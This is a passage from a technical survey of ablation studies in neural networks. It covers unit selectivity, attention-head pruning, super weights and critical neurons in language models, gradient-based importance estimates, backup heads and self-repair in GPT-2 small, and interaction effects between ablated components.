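$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

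They compared each unit's selectivity with the loss from ablating it, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

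Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. If this holds more widely, single ablation will tend to find smaller effects in networks that do better on new data.

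Whether selective units appear to matter depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or by class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablated units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so these two losses lowered it by only about 0.1 points.

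Zhou and colleagues found that removing any one unit from the last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 class drops would probably be above zero even for an irrelevant unit, but a 10-point drop means 20 more errors on the 200 test images for that class. The damaged classes also fit what the units respond to. For example, removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls mainly hurt the classes "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring".

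When Zhou and colleagues ranked units by the drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class instead of the drop in overall accuracy, selective units tended to rank higher. The relationship may not be strong, since Barrett and colleagues give a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude and note that many highly selective units were unimportant even by this measure. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

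### From single units to the whole network

By 2020, studies of selectivity had produced conflicting results, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this may be because they relied on single ablation. In one study it cites, removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another, selectivity looked unhelpful when the researchers ablated single units but beneficial when they removed many units in succession.

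Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too readily treat one unit as representative of a network, or as responsible for a distinct part of its behaviour. Their examples include the "sentiment neuron", which other researchers had found in a network trained to predict text. The neuron's activity tracked whether the text was positive or negative, but when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

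Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablating units after training can't show whether the network needed to develop class-selective units, because it developed with them present. To test that, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks were much less selective but performed about as well, and sometimes better. Similarly, silencing a worm's neuron during a test can give a different result from silencing it throughout development.

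### Attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied zero ablation to the attention heads of two transformers. One was BERT, trained further to judge how two sentences are logically related. The other translated English into French and scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Its encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing one head at a time changed the score significantly for only eight of them, and for four of those eight the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points. With a significance threshold of 0.01, 96 tests would produce about one significant result by chance.

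Many layers also needed only one head. Reducing any one layer of BERT from 12 heads to its best head made no significant difference. But in the translator, keeping only one head in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input lowered the score by more than 13 BLEU points.

Michel and colleagues also removed heads from across each model, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove about 20% of the translator's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but removing more made performance drop sharply.

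The difference between important and unimportant heads emerged during training. In a smaller translation model, removing heads after one or two passes through the training data lowered the score in proportion to the number removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

### Language models that depend on one weight

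Researchers can also ablate something smaller than a unit, such as a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one of the billions of weights in Llama-7B to zero made the model produce gibberish. They measured the damage by average accuracy on seven benchmarks and by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A model that considered $k$ tokens equally likely at every step would have a perplexity of $k$, so lower perplexity is better.

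| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.09 | 720.57 |

The third row is the control. It shows that deleting a large weight does not always cause a collapse, since some of the 7,000 were larger than the super weight.

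The super weight is in the last matrix of an early feed-forward block. It helps produce one very large number in the residual stream, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation. This number keeps the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%.

To find out how much of the damage came from losing the super activation, Yu and colleagues restored it without restoring the weight. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true share may be smaller, because two of the seven benchmark scores after restoration are identical to the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The other five give a recovery of about 31%. On Wikipedia text, the recovery measured by average loss per token is only about 10%. Much of the damage from removing the weight therefore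 seems to have some other cause.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. Zeroing one to six weights sharply raised perplexity in all five, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. That model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, perhaps because it only had to rank four given answers. A ranking based on that test alone would greatly understate the damage.

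Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. However, Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that produce extreme activations. The result shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but these five models may still have super weights.

The evidence of variation is better among mixture-of-experts models, which divide their feed-forward layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) used activations to look for super weights in several of these models. Zeroing the candidates stopped Qwen3-MoE from writing coherently, but the other models still could. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified the three experts that contained Qwen3-MoE's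 super weights, and reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in such models. Wesel suggests that spreading work across experts usually prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this.

### Small groups of critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for neurons instead of weights. They added random noise to a model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed. They set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. The models included Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the five in which Subramanian and colleagues found no effect from deleting the largest weights.

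The collapse usually came suddenly. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. With one critical neuron set to zero, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74%. With two, the probability fell to 46%, but "Paris" was still the top answer. With three, it fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 tokens ranked higher.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar result in models that process both images and text. Setting four neurons to zero ruined LLaVA-1.5-7B, while removing equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

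### Estimating the ranking from gradients

Ablating every unit separately is impractical in a large model. Llama-3.2-1B has about 62 million neurons by Qin and colleagues' figures, so testing each one would take about two years at one second per evaluation. Researchers therefore often use gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each unit and can be calculated for all units at once.

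Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone. They scored each head by the average size of the slope at $\xi_h = 1$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on input $x$. If the loss changed along a straight line as $\xi_h$ fell to 0, the slope would give the effect of ablation on each input exactly. But suppose the loss stays at 1 until $\xi_h$ falls to 0.2 and then climbs to 5. The slope at the start is zero, although ablating the head raises the loss by 4.

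Even so, removing heads in order of this estimate preserved performance better than removing them in order of their measured single-ablation effects. The absolute value may be part of the reason. If a head helps on some sentences and hurts on others, the two effects can cancel in an average, making the head look unimportant. $I_h$ includes both effects because it averages absolute values.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared a different gradient score with the measured effects of ablation in very small transformers. Each had 20 components (16 heads and four feed-forward blocks). Ye trained them to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. The correlation between the gradient ranking and the ablation ranking averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting. Across the ten sorting models, which differed only in their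 random starting point, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

On the sorting task, gradients tended to overrate heads in the second layer and underrate heads in the last. Ye calls the overrated components "gradient bloats" and the underrated ones "hidden heroes". Removing two heroes from the reversing models lowered accuracy by an average of 36 points. Ye had defined heroes partly by the damage their removal caused, so this result isn't independent evidence that gradients underrate important components. The bloats still had some use, since removing them together from the sorting models did far more damage than removing them one at a time.

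Ye's score measures how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, whereas Michel and colleagues' score measures how sensitive it is to the strength of a head's output. The low correlation on sorting is therefore evidence against using Ye's score to predict ablation effects, but weaker evidence against using Michel and colleagues' score. Qin and colleagues also tested a gradient ranking of individual neurons in three models with about 70 billion parameters. Removing up to 1,000 of the top-ranked neurons raised perplexity only modestly, while removing three to seven of the neurons they had identified as critical ruined the same models.

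### How far rankings agree

Results agree most in the most extreme cases. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in every one. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons in a model whether they used news, biography or encyclopedia text, in any of five languages, as long as the text had more than ten tokens. Further training doesn't seem to move these weak points either, since Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same places in two models before and after training them to follow instructions. Testing with only one prompt may still be misleading. Wesel found that some spikes appeared with a single test sentence but disappeared in an average over 100 varied prompts.

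Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on text from a different source. The effects of removing each head correlated at more than 0.5 with the original effects, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. The ranking of the other heads is probably less reliable, because most heads had effects too small to distinguish from zero.

Comparing rankings between separately trained models is harder because their units don't correspond. The heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so their numbering means nothing across models. Ye notes that the fourth head of the last layer was a hidden hero in seven of ten sorting models and takes this as a sign of a stable role. However, the last layer had 17 heroes across the ten models, about four per head, and by my rough calculation one of its four heads would reach seven by chance about a quarter of the time. Only the pattern across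 layers is stable between models.

There is less evidence on whether the replacement value changes the rankings. Ye used both mean and zero ablation, and their correlations with gradients were similar, at 0.72 and 0.73 for reversing and 0.27 and 0.34 for sorting. Two rankings can correlate equally well with a third and still differ from each other, so these results do not show that mean and zero ablation ranked the components similarly.

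### What a large effect shows

If removing a unit has a large effect and removing comparable units has little, the network depends on that unit under that intervention. The super weight is a good example. Yu and colleagues compared it with thousands of other large weights, measured the damage in several ways, and traced part of the mechanism. Another group then replicated the result.

A super activation has nearly the same value on every prompt, so the model probably depends on it as a constant, like the output of unit A in the example above. Replacing it with its average at the same position should therefore do little damage, and it might rank near the bottom under mean ablation.

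Zeroing such a constant may also push later layers into states that never occur in normal use. After Qin and colleagues removed four neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, its perplexity was about 1.6 million. Treating every token as equally likely would give a perplexity of about 128,000, the size of the Llama 3 vocabulary. The damaged model did much worse, so it was assigning extremely low probabilities to the right tokens. A model that had only lost some information could still guess common words. The collapse looks more like a disruption of all later computation than the loss of a specific ability.

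Rankings can still be useful for pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. A developer can test the pruned model directly, so the ranking only has to suggest what to remove. Removing half of BERT's heads let Michel and colleagues process up to 17.5% more examples per second. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ranks individual weights by their size multiplied by the size of their inputs. Without retraining, this works much better than ranking them by size alone. Kadem and Zheng describe a method by Voita and colleagues in which the model learns during training which heads it can switch off.

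### What a small effect leaves open

A unit can rank low even though it matters. Like the unit that responds to beds, it may be needed only for inputs that make up a small part of the test. It may help on some inputs and hurt on others, so the average change is close to zero. The test may be too small to detect its effect. Other units may also perform its function when it is removed.

Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Their results show that single ablations can reveal very little about the loss when neurons are removed together.

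| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Removing one neuron raised perplexity by at most about 3%, and perplexity stayed below 25 as long as any one of the four remained. Testing all the pairs, or even all the triples, would not have predicted the collapse when all four were removed.

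A single-ablation ranking might still have put these neurons near the top. Qin and colleagues do not report the effect of removing each of the other neurons, but in a model with 62 million neurons, a 3% rise from removing one is probably unusual. The ranking could then have identified the right neurons without showing the effect of removing all four.

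## Backup components and joint ablation in language models

Removing the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B had little effect until all four were gone, but the experiment did not examine how the remaining ones kept the model working. Researchers know much more about a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small, including roughly what each head does and how the others change when some are removed.

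### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the earlier example about Mary and John, the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Some early heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the repeated subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Three name movers then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two negative name movers lower that logit.

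Kevin Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the three name movers together. Eight other heads then had direct effects on the margin that exceeded a chosen threshold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that only four of the eight otherwise behave like name movers, so "backup" describes how a head responds to the ablation more than what it normally does.

Gong and colleagues used zero ablation to measure how much these heads contribute, separately and together. In the intact model, the logit margin between the two names averaged 2.57.

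| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If the eleven heads acted independently, removing all of them would lower the margin by 0.67. Treating the name movers as one part and the backups as another gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, so more than half of the joint loss appears only when both groups are removed. Random groups of the same size showed no such excess. The eleven heads don't account for the whole behaviour, because without them the margin is still 1.27 and the model ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts.

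The loss of 0.28 is small compared with the name movers' direct contribution to the margin, which is 2.52 in the intact model. A head's direct contribution is the effect of its own output on the margin, leaving aside how later layers respond to it. When the name movers are removed, the backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17, so about half of the replacement comes from heads that are not on the list of backups. Much of that half comes from those heads no longer lowering the margin, as they did in the intact model.

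### Earlier findings on self-repair

In self-repair, a network's later components respond to an ablation in a way that partly preserves its output, without any retraining. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported it in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, later layers changed their behaviour and partly compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the logit of the leading token, so these layers can compensate for an ablation just by lowering it less.

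Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it enters each component. If a head adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 4, the total has length 5. Rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the rest to 4/5. Without the head, the rest is rescaled to length 1, so its influence is 25% greater even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a few late neurons that normally erase some of a head's contribution and erase less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

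Normalisation explains little of the response in two later experiments. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its values in the intact model, the backups' effects still grew 81% as much as they did without the fix. In a different task, Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Kevin Wang and colleagues could look for backups because they already understood the task. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, doesn't use the right answers. It compares each head's effect before and after the loss of a chosen primary set, here the three name movers:

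1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all 50,257 tokens at the position of the answer.
2. Ablate one of the other 141 heads, record how the logits change, and restore it. Repeat for every head.
3. Ablate the three name movers together and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. Keep the name movers ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads in turn, and record the change from the new baseline.
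5. Calculate the size of each change, subtract a head's size in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

For one prompt, the size of a change is

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ and $p_t$ is the probability of that token in the intact model. If an ablation lowers every logit by 1, the size is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same. If it lowers only one logit by 1, the size is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50% but about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 1%. The measure therefore gives most weight to changes that would alter the model's prediction.

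The table shows how well several rankings recovered the eight known backups. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC | Backups in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0 |
| Best gradient score from the intact model | 0.665 | 0 |
| Effect after the name movers are gone (step 4) | 0.758 | 1 |
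| Growth in effect (step 5) | 0.941 | 4 |

The subtraction matters because many heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. Although the score of 0.941 is high, only half of the top eight heads are known backups. Some of the others may be backups that nobody has labelled. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the top eight together, the margin on a typical prompt differed by 0.99 from its value without the name movers and the known backups. With eight random heads in place of the top eight, the difference was 1.24. Removing the top eight therefore only loosely reproduces the effect of removing the known backups.

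The labels also favour the method, since Kevin Wang and colleagues had defined backups by their response to losing the name movers. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues used the intact model alone to build a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 at recovering these heads, while single ablation scored 0.444.

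Another control tested whether any comparable damage would reveal the same backup heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 groups that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and total effect on the logits. When these groups replaced the name movers as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

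The backup heads' response to the removal also affects the model's answer. After the name movers were removed, holding the eight backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. That is about a quarter of the gap between the name movers' direct contribution and the loss from removing them, although other heads may also have responded when the backups were held fixed.

Some information about backups is available without ablation. In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely their output strength follows that of the name movers scored 0.93. This result does not contradict the proof that measurements of single units can miss a dormant backup, because the ranking measures a relation between heads. A researcher who knows the name movers may therefore not need to remove them to list candidate backups.

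### Tests beyond the known backups

The evidence from other models is weaker, because nobody has labelled their backups. Gong and colleagues studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In eight models from six families, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. This impaired copying 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the same four with ten random heads.

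A ranking by single ablation did even better on three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The test also can't distinguish backups from heads that contribute to copying without being backups. In a more direct test on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with the repair it contributed, which they measured by freezing its output after removing the primary set. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

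The method requires a primary set, but that set can be incomplete. Using a single name mover still gave a score of 0.94. Including the wrong heads does more harm, since adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced the score to 0.74.

### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the responding components already push against the signal in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than switching on a dormant part. To test this, they needed to weaken a signal gradually instead of deleting it.

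They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the activity of these core neurons to a value $v$ and described it as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's normal activity on the statement, $a'$ is its activity on the partner statement, and $m$ is the midpoint between them. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activity at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2.

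Zero ablation of this neuron gives a dose of −2, which replaces the signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false". If the two activities were 5 and 3 instead, the dose would be −4. Zero ablation can therefore give a different dose on every prompt. Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but that dose also varies. For the name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for the name mover 9.9.

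To measure how much a later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the unit's activity with its value on the partner statement, with the core neurons at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. The contributions of most of the 81 units followed a nearly straight line, $\text{own} + \gamma\lambda$. The researchers call units with a negative slope counterweights because they contributed more as the signal weakened.

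For the four featured counterweights, "release" means opposing the right verdict less strongly than before. By the fitted lines, all four still opposed it at a dose of 0. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, one neuron's contribution rose from about −3 to −1.8.

The researchers tested the straight line by fitting it to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and using it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range. Curves fitted to the same three doses predicted more accurately, so the experiment supports a response that is smooth and roughly, but not exactly, linear. It is also evidence against a part that stays inactive until the signal is nearly gone and then switches on. The response levelled off at doses beyond −1.

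On the name-completion task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. Ten other heads in the circuit are in later layers and can respond. Seven followed the law with negative slopes, and two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The tenth, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers also controlled the other negative name mover, 10.7. Head 11.10 had apparently been responding to 9.6 and 9.9 through 10.7.

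These results cover one yes-or-no task in the larger models and one circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers also chose the 81 units for outputs that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about other units.

### Dormant backup or standing counterweight?

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps, removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of their output. The average loss from ablating a backup was 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, respectively. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. Even the perfectly dormant backup in their proof follows a straight line, since its contribution is $(1-q)w$, where $q$ is the strength of the primary signal. Its own value, $w$, and its slope, $-w$, happen to cancel in the intact model, where $q=1$.

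The known backups together contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so they are already active and their net effect supports the right answer. They are counterweights only in that they contribute less when the name movers contribute more.

Suppose a developer ablates the main source of an unwanted behaviour and the behaviour survives. Removing a unit that responded to the ablation should help if that unit now promotes the behaviour, but would make things worse if it still opposes the behaviour, only less than before. The score in conditional co-ablation can't distinguish these cases because it measures the size of an effect and not its direction.

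Both accounts imply that ranking parts by single ablations understates the importance of those whose loss other parts make up for. Gong and colleagues' remedy is to remove the top-ranked parts and rank the rest again. The work of Ahmad and colleagues raises another problem with the ranking, because the losses of different units are not directly comparable if the same ablation gives them different doses. Researchers should at least report the doses.

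As the example of the two rocks showed, parts can also look dispensable when nothing responds to their loss. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this can happen even when copying any one part's output between two prompts changes the answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two parts' outputs is positive and "no" otherwise. Each part outputs 2 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B. Ablating either part leaves both answers unchanged. But copying either part's output from A to B makes the sum 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which changes the answer on B from "no" to "yes".

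### Pairs and groups in the name-completion circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between particular heads by replacing each head's output with its output on a prompt that contains three different names. A head's interaction with the three name movers is how much the loss from ablating that head grows when the name movers are also ablated. The next table compares these interactions with the slopes from the dose experiment.

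| Head | Role | Interaction with the name movers | Slope $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.10 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | within 0.02 of zero | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Backup | within 0.02 of zero | −0.004 (not reliable) |

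The two studies used different interventions, and Ahmad and colleagues varied only two of the three name movers. Even so, the same three heads respond most in both studies, in the same order. Head 10.1 responds little or not at all in both, although it is on the list of backups.

Head 10.7 has by far the largest interaction, but it is not a substitute for the name movers. In the intact model, ablating it raises the margin by 1.25, because it suppresses the right name. Once the name movers are ablated, ablating it lowers the margin by 0.27. A positive interaction can therefore come from a head that stops reducing the margin, as well as from one that replaces the name movers. Conditional co-ablation would tend to rank 10.7 low, because the size of its effect on the margin falls from 1.25 to 0.27.

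Single tests of the same head can give very different results, as they do for the name mover 9.9. Restoring its output on the corrupted prompt raises the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Ablating it on the normal prompt lowers the margin by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth.

Other pairs in the circuit have negative interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name. In every pair, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the single losses, by between 0.004 and 0.503. This is expected if the two heads carry out successive steps in one process.

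The same is true of the circuit as a whole and the rest of the model. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the margin by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowers it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The interaction is −2.52, after rounding. The other heads help when the circuit is intact, but without it they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them as well recovers 1.08 of the lost margin.

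Aghilar and colleagues show that a single number for each pair can hide such dependence on context. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are on. If the third switch is off, turning on either of the others alone lights the lamp, but turning on both leaves it dark. If the third is on, turning on either of the others alone darkens the lamp, but turning on both leaves it lit. The interaction between the first two switches is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on, so it averages zero. For ten heads of the name-completion circuit, they therefore tested every combination and recorded how much each head helped in its best and worst contexts. Name mover 9.6 made the prediction worse in at least one context.

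### Tests in other models

Khemais's *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports a search in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for the circuit that performs the same name-completion task. Components in different layers interacted measurably in three of five test cases.

Two neurons can have almost independent effects. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons behind behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, and tested 105 pairs across four models. In Qwen3-4B, among neurons with measurable effects of their own, the joint effect of a pair differed from the sum of the single effects by an average of 2.2%. For the most important neurons, the differences did not amount to a consistent correction to that sum.

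Neurons in the same layer receive the same input, so ablating one can't change the activity of another in that layer. This helps to explain the result, but the choice of which neurons to test may explain more of it. Ablating a perfect backup alone has no measurable effect, so a test limited to neurons with measurable individual effects leaves it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out interactions in behaviours spread over many neurons with very small effects.

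In a model trained on gene activity, by contrast, joint effects were well below the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* studies features, which are directions that a second network extracts from the model's activity. Ablating two features together produced 74% of that sum, and ablating three produced 59%. The joint effect on a later feature was smaller than the sum in 94% of cases and larger in 0.14%.

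The measure may explain much of this shortfall. The study traces connections between features using Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by its spread across cells. Suppose two ablations cause changes with the same average and spread, and these changes add up but vary independently from cell to cell. Ablating both doubles the average change and multiplies the spread by $\sqrt{2}$, so $d$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2. The joint effect is then 71% of the sum of the separate effects, even though the ablations don't interact. For three ablations, the same calculation gives 58%. If the joint ablations used the same measure, the reported 74% and 59% could appear even if the features were independent. One group that combined features from different biological pathways also fell short, at 56%, so the shortfall does not seem to depend on the features having related functions.

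Testing large groups can reveal components that a single-ablation ranking leaves out. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped GPT-2 small's attention heads into communities by how closely the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads. Wang tested it on a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, where only copying can make the second block easier to predict than the first. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and the median for random groups of 30 heads, matched by layer, was 1.9%. The community test replicated in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

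Richard Wang says that removing any one of the other 25 heads has almost no effect, and infers that they hold redundant machinery. They could instead supply information that the induction heads need, or make many small contributions that add up. Holding the outputs of those 25 constant while leaving the five intact would help distinguish these possibilities. The model should still be able to copy if either group can do the whole job alone.

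### Unit size, selection and measure

The four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B had a very large joint effect, while many pairs of heads in GPT-2 small have almost no interaction, so it isn't generally true that large units such as heads have substitutes and single neurons act independently. These studies can't show what difference size makes, because none of them changed the size of the units while keeping the model, task and measure the same.

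The choice of which components to pair explains more of the variation in results than the model, task, measure or kind of unit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept all four the same in GPT-2 small and found positive, negative and near-zero interactions depending on which heads they paired. Researchers who start from known backups will find joint losses greater than the sum of the separate losses, and those who pair successive steps of a computation will find smaller ones. Averaging these results would not show how common backups are in language models, because researchers did not choose the pairs at random.

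The replacement value also affects the size of an interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a formula for the interaction between one component $M$ and the signals that bypass it:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and in the bypassing signals between the two prompts, and $\bar H$ measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. The interaction shrinks if the prompts are similar and disappears if the later layers respond linearly. When the second prompt only swapped the two names, ranking heads by ablating them or by restoring them gave nearly the same order (correlation 0.92). When the second prompt contained three different names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A study that uses very similar prompts may therefore miss most of a network's interactions.

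### The cost of testing pairs

Gong and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time on 48 prompts, which took a total of 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per ablation. At that speed, larger tests would take the following times.

| Parts removed together in GPT-2 small | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
| Three heads | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
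| Two of 36,864 neurons | about 679 million | 158 days |
| Eleven heads | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | 6 million years |

Testing every pair of heads in a small model is easy, and it would have given strong hints about the backups. Gong and colleagues recovered the known backups with a score of 0.927 using only the interactions of each head with each single name mover, almost as high as with the full method. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, testing all 523,776 pairs would take about a day at the speed they measured.

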